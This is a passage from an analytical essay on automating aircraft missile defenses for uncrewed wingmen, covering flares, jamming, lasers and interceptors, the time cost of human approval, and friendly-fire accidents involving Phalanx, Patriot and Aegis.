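A false missile warning was not the reported cause in any of these accounts. The New Jersey fire followed a release by the pilot, so human control does not prevent such accidents. The cases don't show how often automatic suites release flares by mistake, because air forces have little reason to announce flares that burn out harmlessly.

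These costs have to be weighed against the value of the aircraft. Suppose a helicopter is worth $20 million and flares raise its chance of surviving a real missile by 50 percentage points. If 1 warning in 100 is real, responding to a warning is worth on average 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $100,000, before counting the lives of the crew. A few flares cost far less than that, so it makes sense to respond to every warning, even though 99 in 100 are false.

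The same calculation favors flares on an uncrewed wingman, because even with no crew to protect and an aircraft worth only $2 million, the average benefit is $10,000 per warning. The calculation changes when the response is a weapon. At this error rate, a wingman that fired an interceptor at every warning would launch about a hundred at nothing for each real missile it engaged, and any of them could hit a friendly aircraft or fall on someone below. Crews tolerate needless flares, but that is no evidence that anyone would tolerate needless interceptor launches.

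### Do the suites work in combat?

The calculation assumes that flares and jamming improve an aircraft's chances. They probably do, but public evidence doesn't show by how much. In BAE Systems' *Common Missile Warning System Enhanced to Improve Soldier Survivability* (2014), a director of the company credited the warning system that the Army had suspended in 2005 with "saving countless aircraft and lives" over more than 2 million combat hours. Those hours measure how much the military used the system, so they don't show how many missiles it defeated.

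Counting misses doesn't show whether a self-protection suite works, because many missiles miss anyway. redOrbit's *Protecting Airliners Against MANPADS Threats* cites data from Iraq in which only 20 percent of the shoulder-fired missiles launched at aircraft without infrared countermeasures hit them. The figure is rough, and if some misses went unreported, the true hit rate was lower. At a 20 percent hit rate, ten missiles in a row would miss undefended aircraft about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so a suite could go ten attacks without a hit and have made no difference.

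Tests can do better by comparing flights with and without the suite, but testers don't always get the data. The Pentagon's testers judged the F-15's new suite, EPAWSS, effective after flights in which American aircraft played the enemy. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat Less Clear*, they could not properly assess its jamming because the threats in the open-air tests were not realistic enough and nobody had collected comparison data without the suite. EPAWSS also raised many false alarms about faults in its own equipment, though fewer as testing went on. A fuller version of the assessment is secret, as is the test office's 2006 report to Congress on the Army's warning system.

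Losses are no easier to interpret. Ukraine claims to have shot down Russian Il-76 transports, a type that carries radar warning equipment, jammers, flares and chaff. According to JED's *Big Picture Solutions for Large Aircraft Protection* (2023), unclassified sources don't establish which weapon was responsible, and detailed US intelligence reportedly helped the defenders prepare. If the claim is true, this equipment failed to save the aircraft, but no equipment could easily protect a large, slow transport flying toward defenders who expect it.

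The best-known dispute concerns the Rafale that India lost on May 7, 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) and The Defense Post's *Rafale’s SPECTRA EW Suite Under Scrutiny After Indo-Pak Clashes* both reported Chavent's allegation that SPECTRA had failed and that the missile was a PL-15E. Neither adds independent evidence about SPECTRA.

The evidence that India lost a Rafale is much better. India had not acknowledged the loss by that August, and The Aviationist (2025) described the physical evidence as fragments, including engine debris and a MICA, a missile the Rafale carries, still on its pylon. But France's air chief told reporters he had seen evidence that India had lost a Rafale and two other aircraft, according to *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, a Reuters reconstruction of the battle (Shah and Patel, 2025). A Dassault executive also told French lawmakers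 that India had lost a Rafale in operations.

Pakistan claimed to have shot down five aircraft. Shephard Media's *Decisive Edge Air Power Lessons from the India Pakistan Clash* compares that number with pictures of two wrecks, apparently a Rafale and a MiG-29, and notes that air forces have typically claimed two or three victories for each real one.

Officials on both sides told Shah and Patel that the Rafale's performance was not the main problem. The Indian officials blamed faulty intelligence, which had led the pilots to believe that the PL-15's range was only about 150 kilometers and that they were outside it. Pakistani officials said the missile was fired from about 200 kilometers away, and Indian officials said the distance was even greater. At the illustrative speed used earlier, the missile would have flown for more than three minutes toward a pilot who had no reason to expect it.

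The J-10Cs could also receive radar data from a surveillance aircraft farther back, and experts told Reuters that this let them turn off their own radars. If the launching fighter did so, SPECTRA had no signal from it to detect while its radar was off, and the lack of a warning then would not have been a malfunction.

Accounts of the electronic battle conflict. Five Pakistani officials said an electronic attack had reduced the Rafale pilots' situational awareness. Two Indian officials denied that the Rafales were blinded but acknowledged that Pakistan appeared to have disrupted India's Sukhoi fighters. All spoke anonymously, each side had an interest in its own version, and nobody described what SPECTRA had detected or done. The most likely explanation for the loss is surprise and bad intelligence, but SPECTRA's part in it is unknown.

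The mistake about range still matters for automatic defense. Chavent named the export version of the PL-15, whose range is usually quoted as 150 kilometers. A hit from 200 kilometers means either that this missile flies farther than quoted or that Pakistan had a different one. In either case, a threat library that relied on the quoted range would have been wrong, and both the computer's ranking of threats and the pilot's map could have repeated the error.

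### Is an automatic response too predictable?

At a NATO symposium in 2002, Cook and colleagues objected that full automation is predictable and opaque. Both objections apply to a suite with a fixed library. An enemy who has watched such a suite respond knows roughly what to expect, whereas a pilot might do something different. The crew also sees the flares released without knowing why. When 1 warning in 100 is real, a pilot who cannot tell what triggered the suite has little idea whether to evade a missile or ignore the release.

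Designers address concerns about predictability mainly by changing the system's data. Rudd Orthner (2019) treats an automated suite as one part of a continuing cycle in which specialists analyze threats and develop countermeasures. An air force that frequently revises its responses gives an enemy less to learn from, and people still vary those responses, but between flights. Rudd Orthner also concedes that these systems may be ineffective without accurate and timely data. This approach therefore works only for air forces with enough specialists and intelligence to keep the data current, and others may have to depend on allies.

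A suite could instead vary its responses in flight, which would make them harder for an enemy to anticipate but also harder for engineers to test and for the crew to understand.

Manufacturers respond to concerns about opacity by appealing to reliability. In Thales' *Electronic warfare*, a product manager argues that aircrews need to know they can trust a system designed to save their lives. People can trust machines they don't understand, as drivers trust antilock brakes, but drivers can feel the brakes work. Few pilots ever see a suite defeat a missile. They mostly see false alarms, and the Army pilots who turned off their warning systems were judging by that evidence.

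An intermediate design would leave the response to the pilot when there is time and let the computer take over when there isn't. This would limit automation to cases where the need for speed justifies it, but the pilot would have to know at every moment whether the computer was in charge, which is hard to keep track of in a fight. An uncrewed wingman's responses would be even harder to understand, because nobody is aboard to notice that the flares went off for no visible reason. The pilot leading it would have to rely on what it transmitted, or wait for specialists to study its recordings after landing.

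## How could an uncrewed wingman stop an incoming missile?

A wingman under attack could turn away, release decoys, jam the enemy's radar, blind the missile's seeker (the sensor in its nose) with a laser, burn the missile with a stronger laser, or fire an interceptor at it. Crewed aircraft already use the first four. The United States has researched the last two, known as hard kill, for years, but has not yet put such a laser or a purpose-built interceptor into service on a combat aircraft. Software also has to tell a missile from everything else that flies toward the wingman, in time for the interceptor to reach it.

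### Maneuver and decoys

Turning away is the mildest response. A missile's rocket motor usually burns for only part of the flight, and then the missile coasts, losing speed with every turn. An aircraft that turns hard or flies away may leave the missile too slow to catch it. Pilots can briefly withstand about nine times the force of gravity (9 g). An uncrewed wingman has no pilot to black out, but its structure still limits how hard it can turn, and a stronger structure costs more.

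A wingman that turns at 5 g, or about 49 meters per second squared, moves about 220 meters off its original path in three seconds (½ × 49 × 3²). That would avoid an unguided rocket, but a guided missile follows the turn, so pilots usually combine maneuvers with decoys or jamming.

A wingman could carry the same chaff and flare dispensers as a crewed fighter and release the cartridges automatically, as the fighter's self-protection suite can. It could also carry newer decoys that contain a small radio transmitter, such as Leonardo's BriteCloud. Crewed aircraft already do all of this, so the precedent covers it.

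### Jamming from a drone

Uncrewed aircraft have made more visible progress with jamming. Britain's StormShroud is a small Tekever AR3 drone that carries a Leonardo jammer called BriteStorm. *Expendable EW drones delivered to the Royal Air Force* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that the Royal Air Force's 216 Squadron declared it ready for initial operations on May 2, 2025. Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences* reports that the jammer assesses the signals around it and chooses the most suitable technique. A machine therefore already makes that choice on an aircraft with no one aboard.

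The squadron is still learning to use it. The RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* reports that the drone first flew in service in June 2025 and that an exercise that December used several at once. Flights continued in Cornwall in February 2026, and work on more advanced autonomy has only begun. DE&S's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025), a notice from the defense ministry's procurement arm, announced plans for a further round of purchases.

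StormShroud, which is launched by catapult and lands by parachute, is too slow to fly beside a fighter. It cruises at 46 knots (85 kilometers per hour), and a Typhoon flying at 900 kilometers per hour is more than ten times as fast. Its crew has to put the drone in place before the fighters arrive, and it can't stay with them when they leave.

The American XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet made by Kratos, can keep up better. In a US Marine Corps trial at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, it operated with F-35 fighters and carried out electronic attack (Scott, 2024, *XQ-58 Valkyrie Demonstrates EA Capabilities for US Marine Corps*). Kratos said the jamming equipment had autonomously found, identified and located several targets (Wylie, 2024, *Electronic Warfare Capabilities Demonstrated for U.S. Marine Corps*).

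The Valkyrie has since moved from experiment to procurement. TWZ's *USMC XQ-58 Valkyrie Development Makes Leap Forward With New Contract* reported that Northrop Grumman announced a contract in January 2026 to develop it with Kratos as the Marines' uncrewed wingman. Electronic warfare will be one of its main missions, according to The Aviationist's *Northrop Grumman, Kratos to Develop XQ-58 Valkyrie as CCA for the USMC* (2026). In August, Kratos announced that the aircraft had again successfully demonstrated electronic warfare in flight, in a statement carried by Seapower Magazine's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026).

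Jamming a radar on a test range is easier than defeating a missile already in flight. But a drone can do much of its jamming before anyone fires, to keep the radar from tracking the fighters. There is more time to decide then than when a missile is on its way, and a person could often approve the jamming in advance for a certain area and period. Shortage of time is therefore a weaker reason to leave people out of the decision to jam.

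### Lasers that blind and lasers that burn

Many transports already carry lasers to defend against heat-seeking missiles. These lasers need little power because they only have to confuse the missile's seeker. Mathison's *AFRC tests KC-135 defense system* reports that the American system, LAIRCM, detects the missile, warns the crew and responds autonomously.

Britain tested a newer system in Sweden. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New air defence laser engages multiple missiles at once* announced in October 2024 that the system had defeated every heat-seeking missile in a live-fire trial, including missiles fired simultaneously. A Thales sensor detects the launch, filters out background clutter and classifies the threat. The sensor then alerts a Leonardo turret, which tracks the missile and points a jamming laser at it. The ministry didn't say how many missiles were fired, so the result may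 be based on only a few shots.

This kind of laser would suit a wingman well, because responding to a false alarm uses up nothing. But it has no effect on radar-guided missiles, including those that threaten a fighter from long range.

A laser that burns through a missile could in principle stop both kinds. The best-known attempt was SHiELD, a US Air Force project to put such a laser in a pod under a fighter. On April 23, 2019, a ground-based laser standing in for SHiELD's shot down several air-launched missiles in flight. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Research Laboratory completes successful shoot down of air-launched missiles* called the technology a future "game changer". Contractors developed the laser, turret and pod separately, and the Air Force planned to fly them together on an F-15 in fiscal 2024.

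That flight never took place. SHiELD's manager said in May 2024 that the program had ended without the Air Force ever installing a laser pod on a test fighter, according to *Another Dead End for Airborne Lasers* (2024). A separate plan to arm a gunship with a laser ended around the same time because of "technical challenges". In 2025, Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Giving Up on Airborne Laser Weapons (For Now)* interpreted new budget documents as a return to basic research.

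Even a working laser could engage only one missile at a time and would have to hold its beam on the target. Clouds and smoke would weaken the beam, and a single turret couldn't cover every direction. TWZ's *Navy Eyes ‘Hard-Kill’ Defenses For Transport, Tanker, and Possibly Unmanned Escort Planes* listed these problems in 2018, when SHiELD was still under way. A small wingman would have less room for power and cooling than an F-15, so the failure to equip the larger aircraft with a laser is a poor sign for equipping a wingman.

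### Interceptor missiles

An interceptor's advantage is that it doesn't depend on fooling the missile. Aviation Week's *Raytheon To Build Mini-Missile Interceptor For Aircraft Self-Defense* gives the example of missiles whose seekers work in two frequency bands and can switch to the second when a jammer disrupts the first. An interceptor that hits such a missile stops it whichever band it is using.

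Tanks already shoot down missiles with explosive charges or bursts of fragments, but this method works poorly for aircraft, according to TWZ's 2018 article. A defense that works only at very close range would act too late against a missile with a proximity fuze. The debris could also damage the aircraft or enter its engines. An aircraft needs an interceptor that flies out to meet the missile at a distance.

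About a decade ago, the US Air Force began work on a small interceptor missile, the Miniature Self-Defense Munition. It wanted a very agile missile about one meter long, a third the length of a Sidewinder, with a cheap passive seeker. The interceptor was meant to destroy incoming missiles by hitting them in the last phase of their flight. According to the Australian magazine ADBR, its purpose was to protect tankers, radar aircraft and large transports. Raytheon won a $375 million contract in 2020. The first order, worth $93 million, covered a missile ready for flight testing and was expected to be completed by October 2023, according to TWZ's *Tiny Missile Interceptor To Defend Aircraft Against Enemy Missile Attacks Moves Forward*.

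According to TWZ's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles Eyed For USAF Tanker*, Raytheon had apparently not shown even a concept of the missile in public by early 2026, more than two years after that date. The project may have stalled or become secret.

Europe's closest equivalent is less advanced. In 2019, MBDA presented a hard-kill concept for Tempest, the British fighter project that later became part of GCAP. *MBDA unveils Team Tempest weapon system concepts* (Hughes) describes an interceptor less than a meter long and weighing about 10 kilograms, which would use an infrared image of the missile to steer into it. MBDA was also considering a same-sized version with a small explosive charge for attacking ground targets. An observer could not tell from the launcher whether such an aircraft carried weapons for defense, attack or both.

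An air force could also use a missile it already has. Diehl Defence, the German maker of the short-range IRIS-T, has promoted it as able to hit attacking missiles as well as aircraft. Ground-launched versions have shot down cruise missiles in Ukraine, but cruise missiles are larger and slower than the missiles that attack fighters, so this is only limited evidence for the claim. Each IRIS-T fired in defense would leave one fewer to use against enemy aircraft.

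Current American plans for hard kill, which means physically destroying an incoming missile, focus on tankers. In February 2026, Kevin Stamey, who manages Air Force programs for tankers and transports, called hard kill "a last line of protection" when jamming and decoys fail. The Air Force then asked for $68 million in its fiscal 2027 budget to start the Large Aircraft Survivability Systems program, and plans to spend $508 million by 2031, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses*. Most of that money is for sensors, processors and weapons that the service has yet to develop.

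In a draft defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force for a plan to have a first active defense system for tankers ready by the end of 2031, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Want USAF to Move Faster in Arming Tankers with Active Defenses*. The committee reasoned that destroying one tanker in effect defeats at least four fighters that need its fuel.

A wingman might carry the interceptors to protect a tanker. In 2018, the US Navy asked companies for a hard-kill system that could defeat at least four to ten missiles, and suggested uncrewed escorts as one place to put it, though it had no plans to buy one. By the Navy's figures, the pod could weigh from 850 to almost 2,900 pounds (about 390 to 1,300 kilograms), which would make it hard to fit on a small aircraft. Even the lightest pod would take up most of the 500 kilograms that the proposed French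 wingman could carry.

Firing more interceptors at each missile improves the odds of stopping it but empties the launcher sooner. If each interceptor had a 70 percent chance of hitting, two would stop a missile 91 percent of the time, but firing two at each of ten missiles would take twenty interceptors.

### How software decides that something is incoming

For all these responses, the software needs to know whether an object is coming toward the aircraft. A simple test assumes that both keep flying straight and calculates how close they will pass. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the wingman and **v** its velocity relative to the wingman. After time t the object will be at **r** + **v**t. The distance is smallest at

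t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and at that moment it is |**r** + **v**t*|. A negative t* means that the object has already passed its closest point and is moving away. A positive t* with a small distance means that it is coming close.

A missile 15 kilometers ahead, offset 20 meters to one side and closing at 1,200 meters per second, would pass 20 meters from the wingman in 12.5 seconds if neither changed course or speed. The software should clearly treat that missile as a threat.

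Now take a friendly fighter 20 kilometers ahead, flying toward the wingman on a path offset 200 meters to one side. Each aircraft flies at 300 meters per second, so they close at 600. In meters, **r** is (20,000, 200) and **v** is (−600, 0), which gives

t* = (20,000 × 600) / 600² ≈ 33 seconds

and a closest distance of 200 meters. If the software treats anything due to pass within 300 meters as incoming, the friendly fighter passes the test just as the missile does. A tighter limit would exclude this fighter but not one that was returning to formation, and it could also exclude a real missile that had not yet turned toward its target.

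The prediction is also less reliable so far ahead. With 33 seconds left, an error of 10 meters per second in the object's measured sideways speed shifts the predicted distance by 330 meters. The same error shifts it by only 40 meters with 4 seconds left, so the software can make a much more reliable prediction if it waits. It can also check how the object responds when the wingman turns. An object that turns too, and keeps bringing the predicted distance back toward zero, is probably following the wingman, although a friendly pilot trying to join up would do the same.

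The wingman has to use other information to tell the missile from the fighter. A missile is smaller, returns a weaker radar echo and is usually faster, though two supersonic fighters flying head-on can close just as quickly. A missile warning system may also have detected the missile's launch. Friendly aircraft can report their positions by data link or answer a coded radio signal. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is off or damaged.

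The hardest object to classify may be a friendly missile. If the wingman flies ahead of its leader and the leader fires an AIM-120 at a distant enemy, the missile may pass close to the wingman. The missile is small, fast and hot, and it carries no transponder, so it would look like a threat. The wingman would need to know that its leader had just fired, so its defense would require a reliable data link.

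The software in the Air Force's tanker program has a wider task. According to the program's budget documents, processors will "decide" which threat is inbound, which aircraft it is aimed at and which weapon is best against it. To find the targeted aircraft, the software must repeat the test for every friendly aircraft nearby, and an error in any of their reported positions could lead to the wrong answer.

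### What waiting for a person costs

Waiting makes the identification more certain but lets the missile come closer. Suppose the software detects a missile 15 kilometers away, closing at 1,200 meters per second, and the wingman at once fires an interceptor that flies at 800 meters per second relative to the wingman. The two approach each other at 2,000 meters per second and meet after 7.5 seconds, 6 kilometers from the wingman. For a detection distance R and a delay d, the meeting point is at

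800 × (R − 1,200d) / 2,000 = 0.4R − 480d

Each second of delay therefore brings it 480 meters closer. These round numbers assume that the interceptor reaches full speed immediately. The table compares an immediate launch with one delayed by 1.5 seconds, the time allowed earlier for a pilot's response, and one delayed by 5 seconds, for a pilot who tries to check the warning.

| Time before launch | Missile detected at 15 km | At 8 km | At 5 km |
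|---|---|---|---|
| None | Meets at 6.0 km | Meets at 3.2 km | Meets at 2.0 km |
| 1.5 seconds | Meets at 5.3 km | Meets at 2.5 km | Meets at 1.3 km |
| 5 seconds | Meets at 3.6 km | Meets at 0.8 km | Missile has already arrived |

If sensors detect the missile 15 kilometers away, a person can spend five seconds deciding whether to launch the interceptor, and it will still meet the missile well away from the wingman. At 5 kilometers, the person has time to approve the launch but not to check whether the warning is right. Better sensors therefore make human approval more practical for hard kill, as they do for jamming and chaff.

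The delay also reduces the chance of a second shot. Suppose the first interceptor misses and the software takes one second to notice. If the first interceptor was launched immediately, the missile is then 4.8 kilometers away and a second interceptor can meet it at 1.9 kilometers. If the first launch waited five seconds for approval, the second interceptor meets the missile at less than 1 kilometer, and fragments from the collision could reach the wingman in under a second. The missile would arrive in two seconds, too soon for another five-second approval.

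An air force could ask the person once, before the fight, to approve interceptions within a set area and period. The wingman could also fire immediately and let the person destroy the interceptor in flight. That would leave up to 7.5 seconds to decide in the 15-kilometer case but only 2.5 in the 5-kilometer case, and a 10-kilogram interceptor would need room for a radio receiver and a way to destroy itself. A third design would ask a person only when the incoming missile is far enough away for the answer to be useful. People would have to choose before takeoff the distance below which the software fires without asking.

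### Protecting itself, protecting its leader, or being lost on purpose

How much defense a wingman needs depends on what its commanders want it to protect. The *Royal Air Force Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* sorts uncrewed aircraft into three tiers. Disposable aircraft fly one or very few missions. Commanders expect "attritable" aircraft to come back but can accept losses. Losing a "survivable" aircraft would seriously affect how the air force fights. If a wingman protects only itself, interceptors are easiest to justify in the survivable tier. For a cheaper aircraft, they may add more cost and weight than its survival is worth, while flares and maneuver may be enough.

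A wingman that protects its crewed leader has more reason to carry them, because a pilot's life is at stake. The same strategy lists protecting high-value aircraft among the tasks that uncrewed aircraft could take over. When a wingman is protecting its leader, the closest-approach test has to use the leader's position and velocity, since a missile aimed at the leader may never come near the wingman.

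A wingman flying ahead of its leader can also give the pilot time to approve a shot. Suppose it is 5 kilometers ahead, directly in the path of the missile from the earlier example. If the wingman fires immediately, its interceptor meets the missile 9 kilometers from the leader, compared with 6 kilometers if the leader fires its own immediately. If the pilot takes five seconds to approve the wingman's shot, the interceptor still meets the missile 6.6 kilometers from the leader. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the missile comes from another direction, and the interceptor may then have to hit a target crossing in front of it.

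A wingman can also protect others by drawing fire. The American MALD, a small air-launched decoy, makes air defenses "pursue the wrong target", a Raytheon executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Molinelli places StormShroud in the RAF's disposable tier, so commanders can risk losing it close to enemy radars. An aircraft in this role needs no interceptor and makes no decision to fire. If it avoided the missile too well, the enemy might fire the next one at the crewed fighter.

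One wingman could have all three roles in a single flight, defending itself on the way to the target, guarding its leader during the attack and drawing missiles away on the return. Each role would call for a different response to the same missile, so the software has to track the wingman's current role, and the leader has to know how the wingman will respond. If the role setting is outdated, the wingman could protect itself when the pilot expected it to take the hit.

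## What happened when automatic defenses were able to kill?

Armed automatic defenses on ships and at ground batteries are a closer precedent than flares for a wingman that fires interceptors on its own. They have stopped missiles that might have killed many people, but they have also killed friendly aircrew. In most of these accidents a person decided to fire, often because the equipment had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile or had failed to identify it as friendly.

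### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot choose a target

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that get past its other defenses. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* places it last, at a range of about one mile, after long-range missiles, larger guns, jamming and chaff. The gun's own radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer checks whether an object's speed and path fit those of an attacking missile, but not whether the object is friendly. The gun then fires about 50 rounds a second and tracks the rounds to correct its aim. The crew decides when to switch it from standby to automatic and can order it to hold fire, but a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last mile in about five seconds.

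Aegis connects a warship's main radar, computers and missile launchers, and can engage targets much farther away. The crew writes rules in advance, which can be based on a target's speed, height, heading, position and identity. The crew can also require human approval for each launch. At the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer classifies what the radar detects as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions). In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches missiles unless an operator intervenes. Under US policy definitions, all three systems are operator-supervised when they fire automatically.

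### Two accidents with Phalanx

On February 25, 1991, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Missouri's decoys confused the missile and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. No Phalanx gun fired. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the crew had switched Missouri's four Phalanx guns to automatic, and that the missile was out of range of the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett.

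The accident happened later that afternoon, during a false alarm. Another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned of a missile. Missouri released chaff, which fell between the battleship and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri. Fandom's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a weak source, calls the chaff explanation an allegation and links the chaff to an attack by two Silkworms. TWZ's account, which separates the attack from the false alarm, is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and the Navy's page describes only one missile.

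Nobody on Jarrett selected the chaff as a target. The crew had left the gun in automatic mode, and Missouri's crew had released chaff to protect their own ship. Each decision was reasonable, but together they put Missouri in the line of fire. An armed wingman could recreate this situation if it flew beside a fighter whose self-protection suite released chaff automatically. Both aircraft would then be responding to the same false alarm, and the wingman might fire at the fighter's chaff.

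The second accident happened during an exercise on June 4, 1996, when the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri rescued them. The Associated Press's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem. In October, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese investigation instead blamed the gunnery officer and the captain.

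The Aviation Safety Network's user-edited *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* puts the target 5.5 to 6 kilometers behind the aircraft, which was flying at 340 knots (175 meters per second). The target would therefore have trailed the aircraft by 31 to 34 seconds. If the crew let the gun fire before the aircraft had passed, the gun would detect the aircraft first. The investigation attributed this to human error, but the error was in deciding when to trust a gun that couldn't tell the aircraft from the target.

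### The Tornado that Patriot took for a missile

Shortly before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet, the Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

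Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The battery was not assigned to shoot at aircraft. A rule that a wingman may fire only at missiles would therefore not fully protect friendly aircraft, because the wingman's software could misclassify an aircraft as a missile.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the British board of inquiry, explains why the computer made this mistake. Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification request. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have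 been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The aircraft's identification equipment should have prevented the launch. It had passed a ground check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for an aircraft that couldn't identify itself, but the crew, unaware of the fault, had no reason to use them.

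The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But having them might not have saved this Tornado, since a transponder without power couldn't have answered in either mode.

The crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the airspace. No one had considered the Patriot batteries' positions and likely fields of fire when planning the route back to the base.

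The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognizing general types of threat and included too little on the threat from Iraq or on false alarms.

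US and British officials explained the accident differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, and reports that the Patriot crew followed their procedures and rules and that investigators found no negligence. In Britain, Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the classification criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British explanation is more complete because it includes the broad classification criteria, which made the aircraft look like a missile. A reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch, but the lack of a reply could not have caused that misclassification on its own.

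The crew made this mistake while following the rules, so the Army couldn't prevent another accident just by enforcing them. The British board found that the rules weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

### The Navy jet and the Defense Science Board

Eleven days later, on April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Operators at two batteries and a command center mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), copied in the AI Incident Database. One battery reported a missile, and the command center labeled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake.

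The command center's staff believed they had to launch quickly. Citing the military's summary, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that they ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack "to launch status", and it fired two interceptors. Such an order can amount to permission to fire, because in automatic mode a battery's computer can fire without a further order once the launchers are ready.

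The summary doesn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes a reporter with a Patriot unit who described false missile tracks appearing on its screens, but this doesn't establish what happened to White.

The three matching identifications were much weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the two batteries used the same type of equipment to observe the same jet, and the center relied on what they reported. If each source made mistakes independently, once in 1,000 times, all three would be wrong together only once in a billion. The same problem could affect a group of wingmen running the same software, since one wingman's agreement with another would add little if both were likely to make the same mistake.

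Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defense a substantial success but identified three main weaknesses. Mode 4 identification had performed "very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises. Air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic", suited to heavy missile attacks rather than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. (In a third friendly-fire incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.)

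The panel recommended more operator control and changes to software, displays and training. Operator approval alone would not be enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado, a friendly aircraft, did decide to launch. That crew also needed information from a source other than the computer that had made the mistake. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley likewise attributed the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work to keep Patriot operators vigilant.

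The people who design and buy a system also influence how its crew will fail. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in software development and procurement, and makes the same argument about USS Vincennes, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain of the Vincennes ordered that launch, so the error was not automatic, but the term "human error" can hide the role of equipment that presents information badly.

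### Friendly fire since 2024

In the more recent cases with a known cause, people decided to fire. Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser had targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

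The Navy's investigation held Gettysburg's captain responsible and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. But the ship's data link and identification system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch didn't know that the identification system wasn't working. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown". The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

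The crews had also had too little practice together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor joint training and cohesion as causes, and says that others aboard the cruiser contributed by not challenging mistakes forcefully enough. The Navy later found that the identification problem affected other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

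The accident also shows how slowly people can stop a mistaken attack. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times's account of the investigation. An interceptor fired by a wingman would reach its target within seconds, leaving people much less time to intervene.

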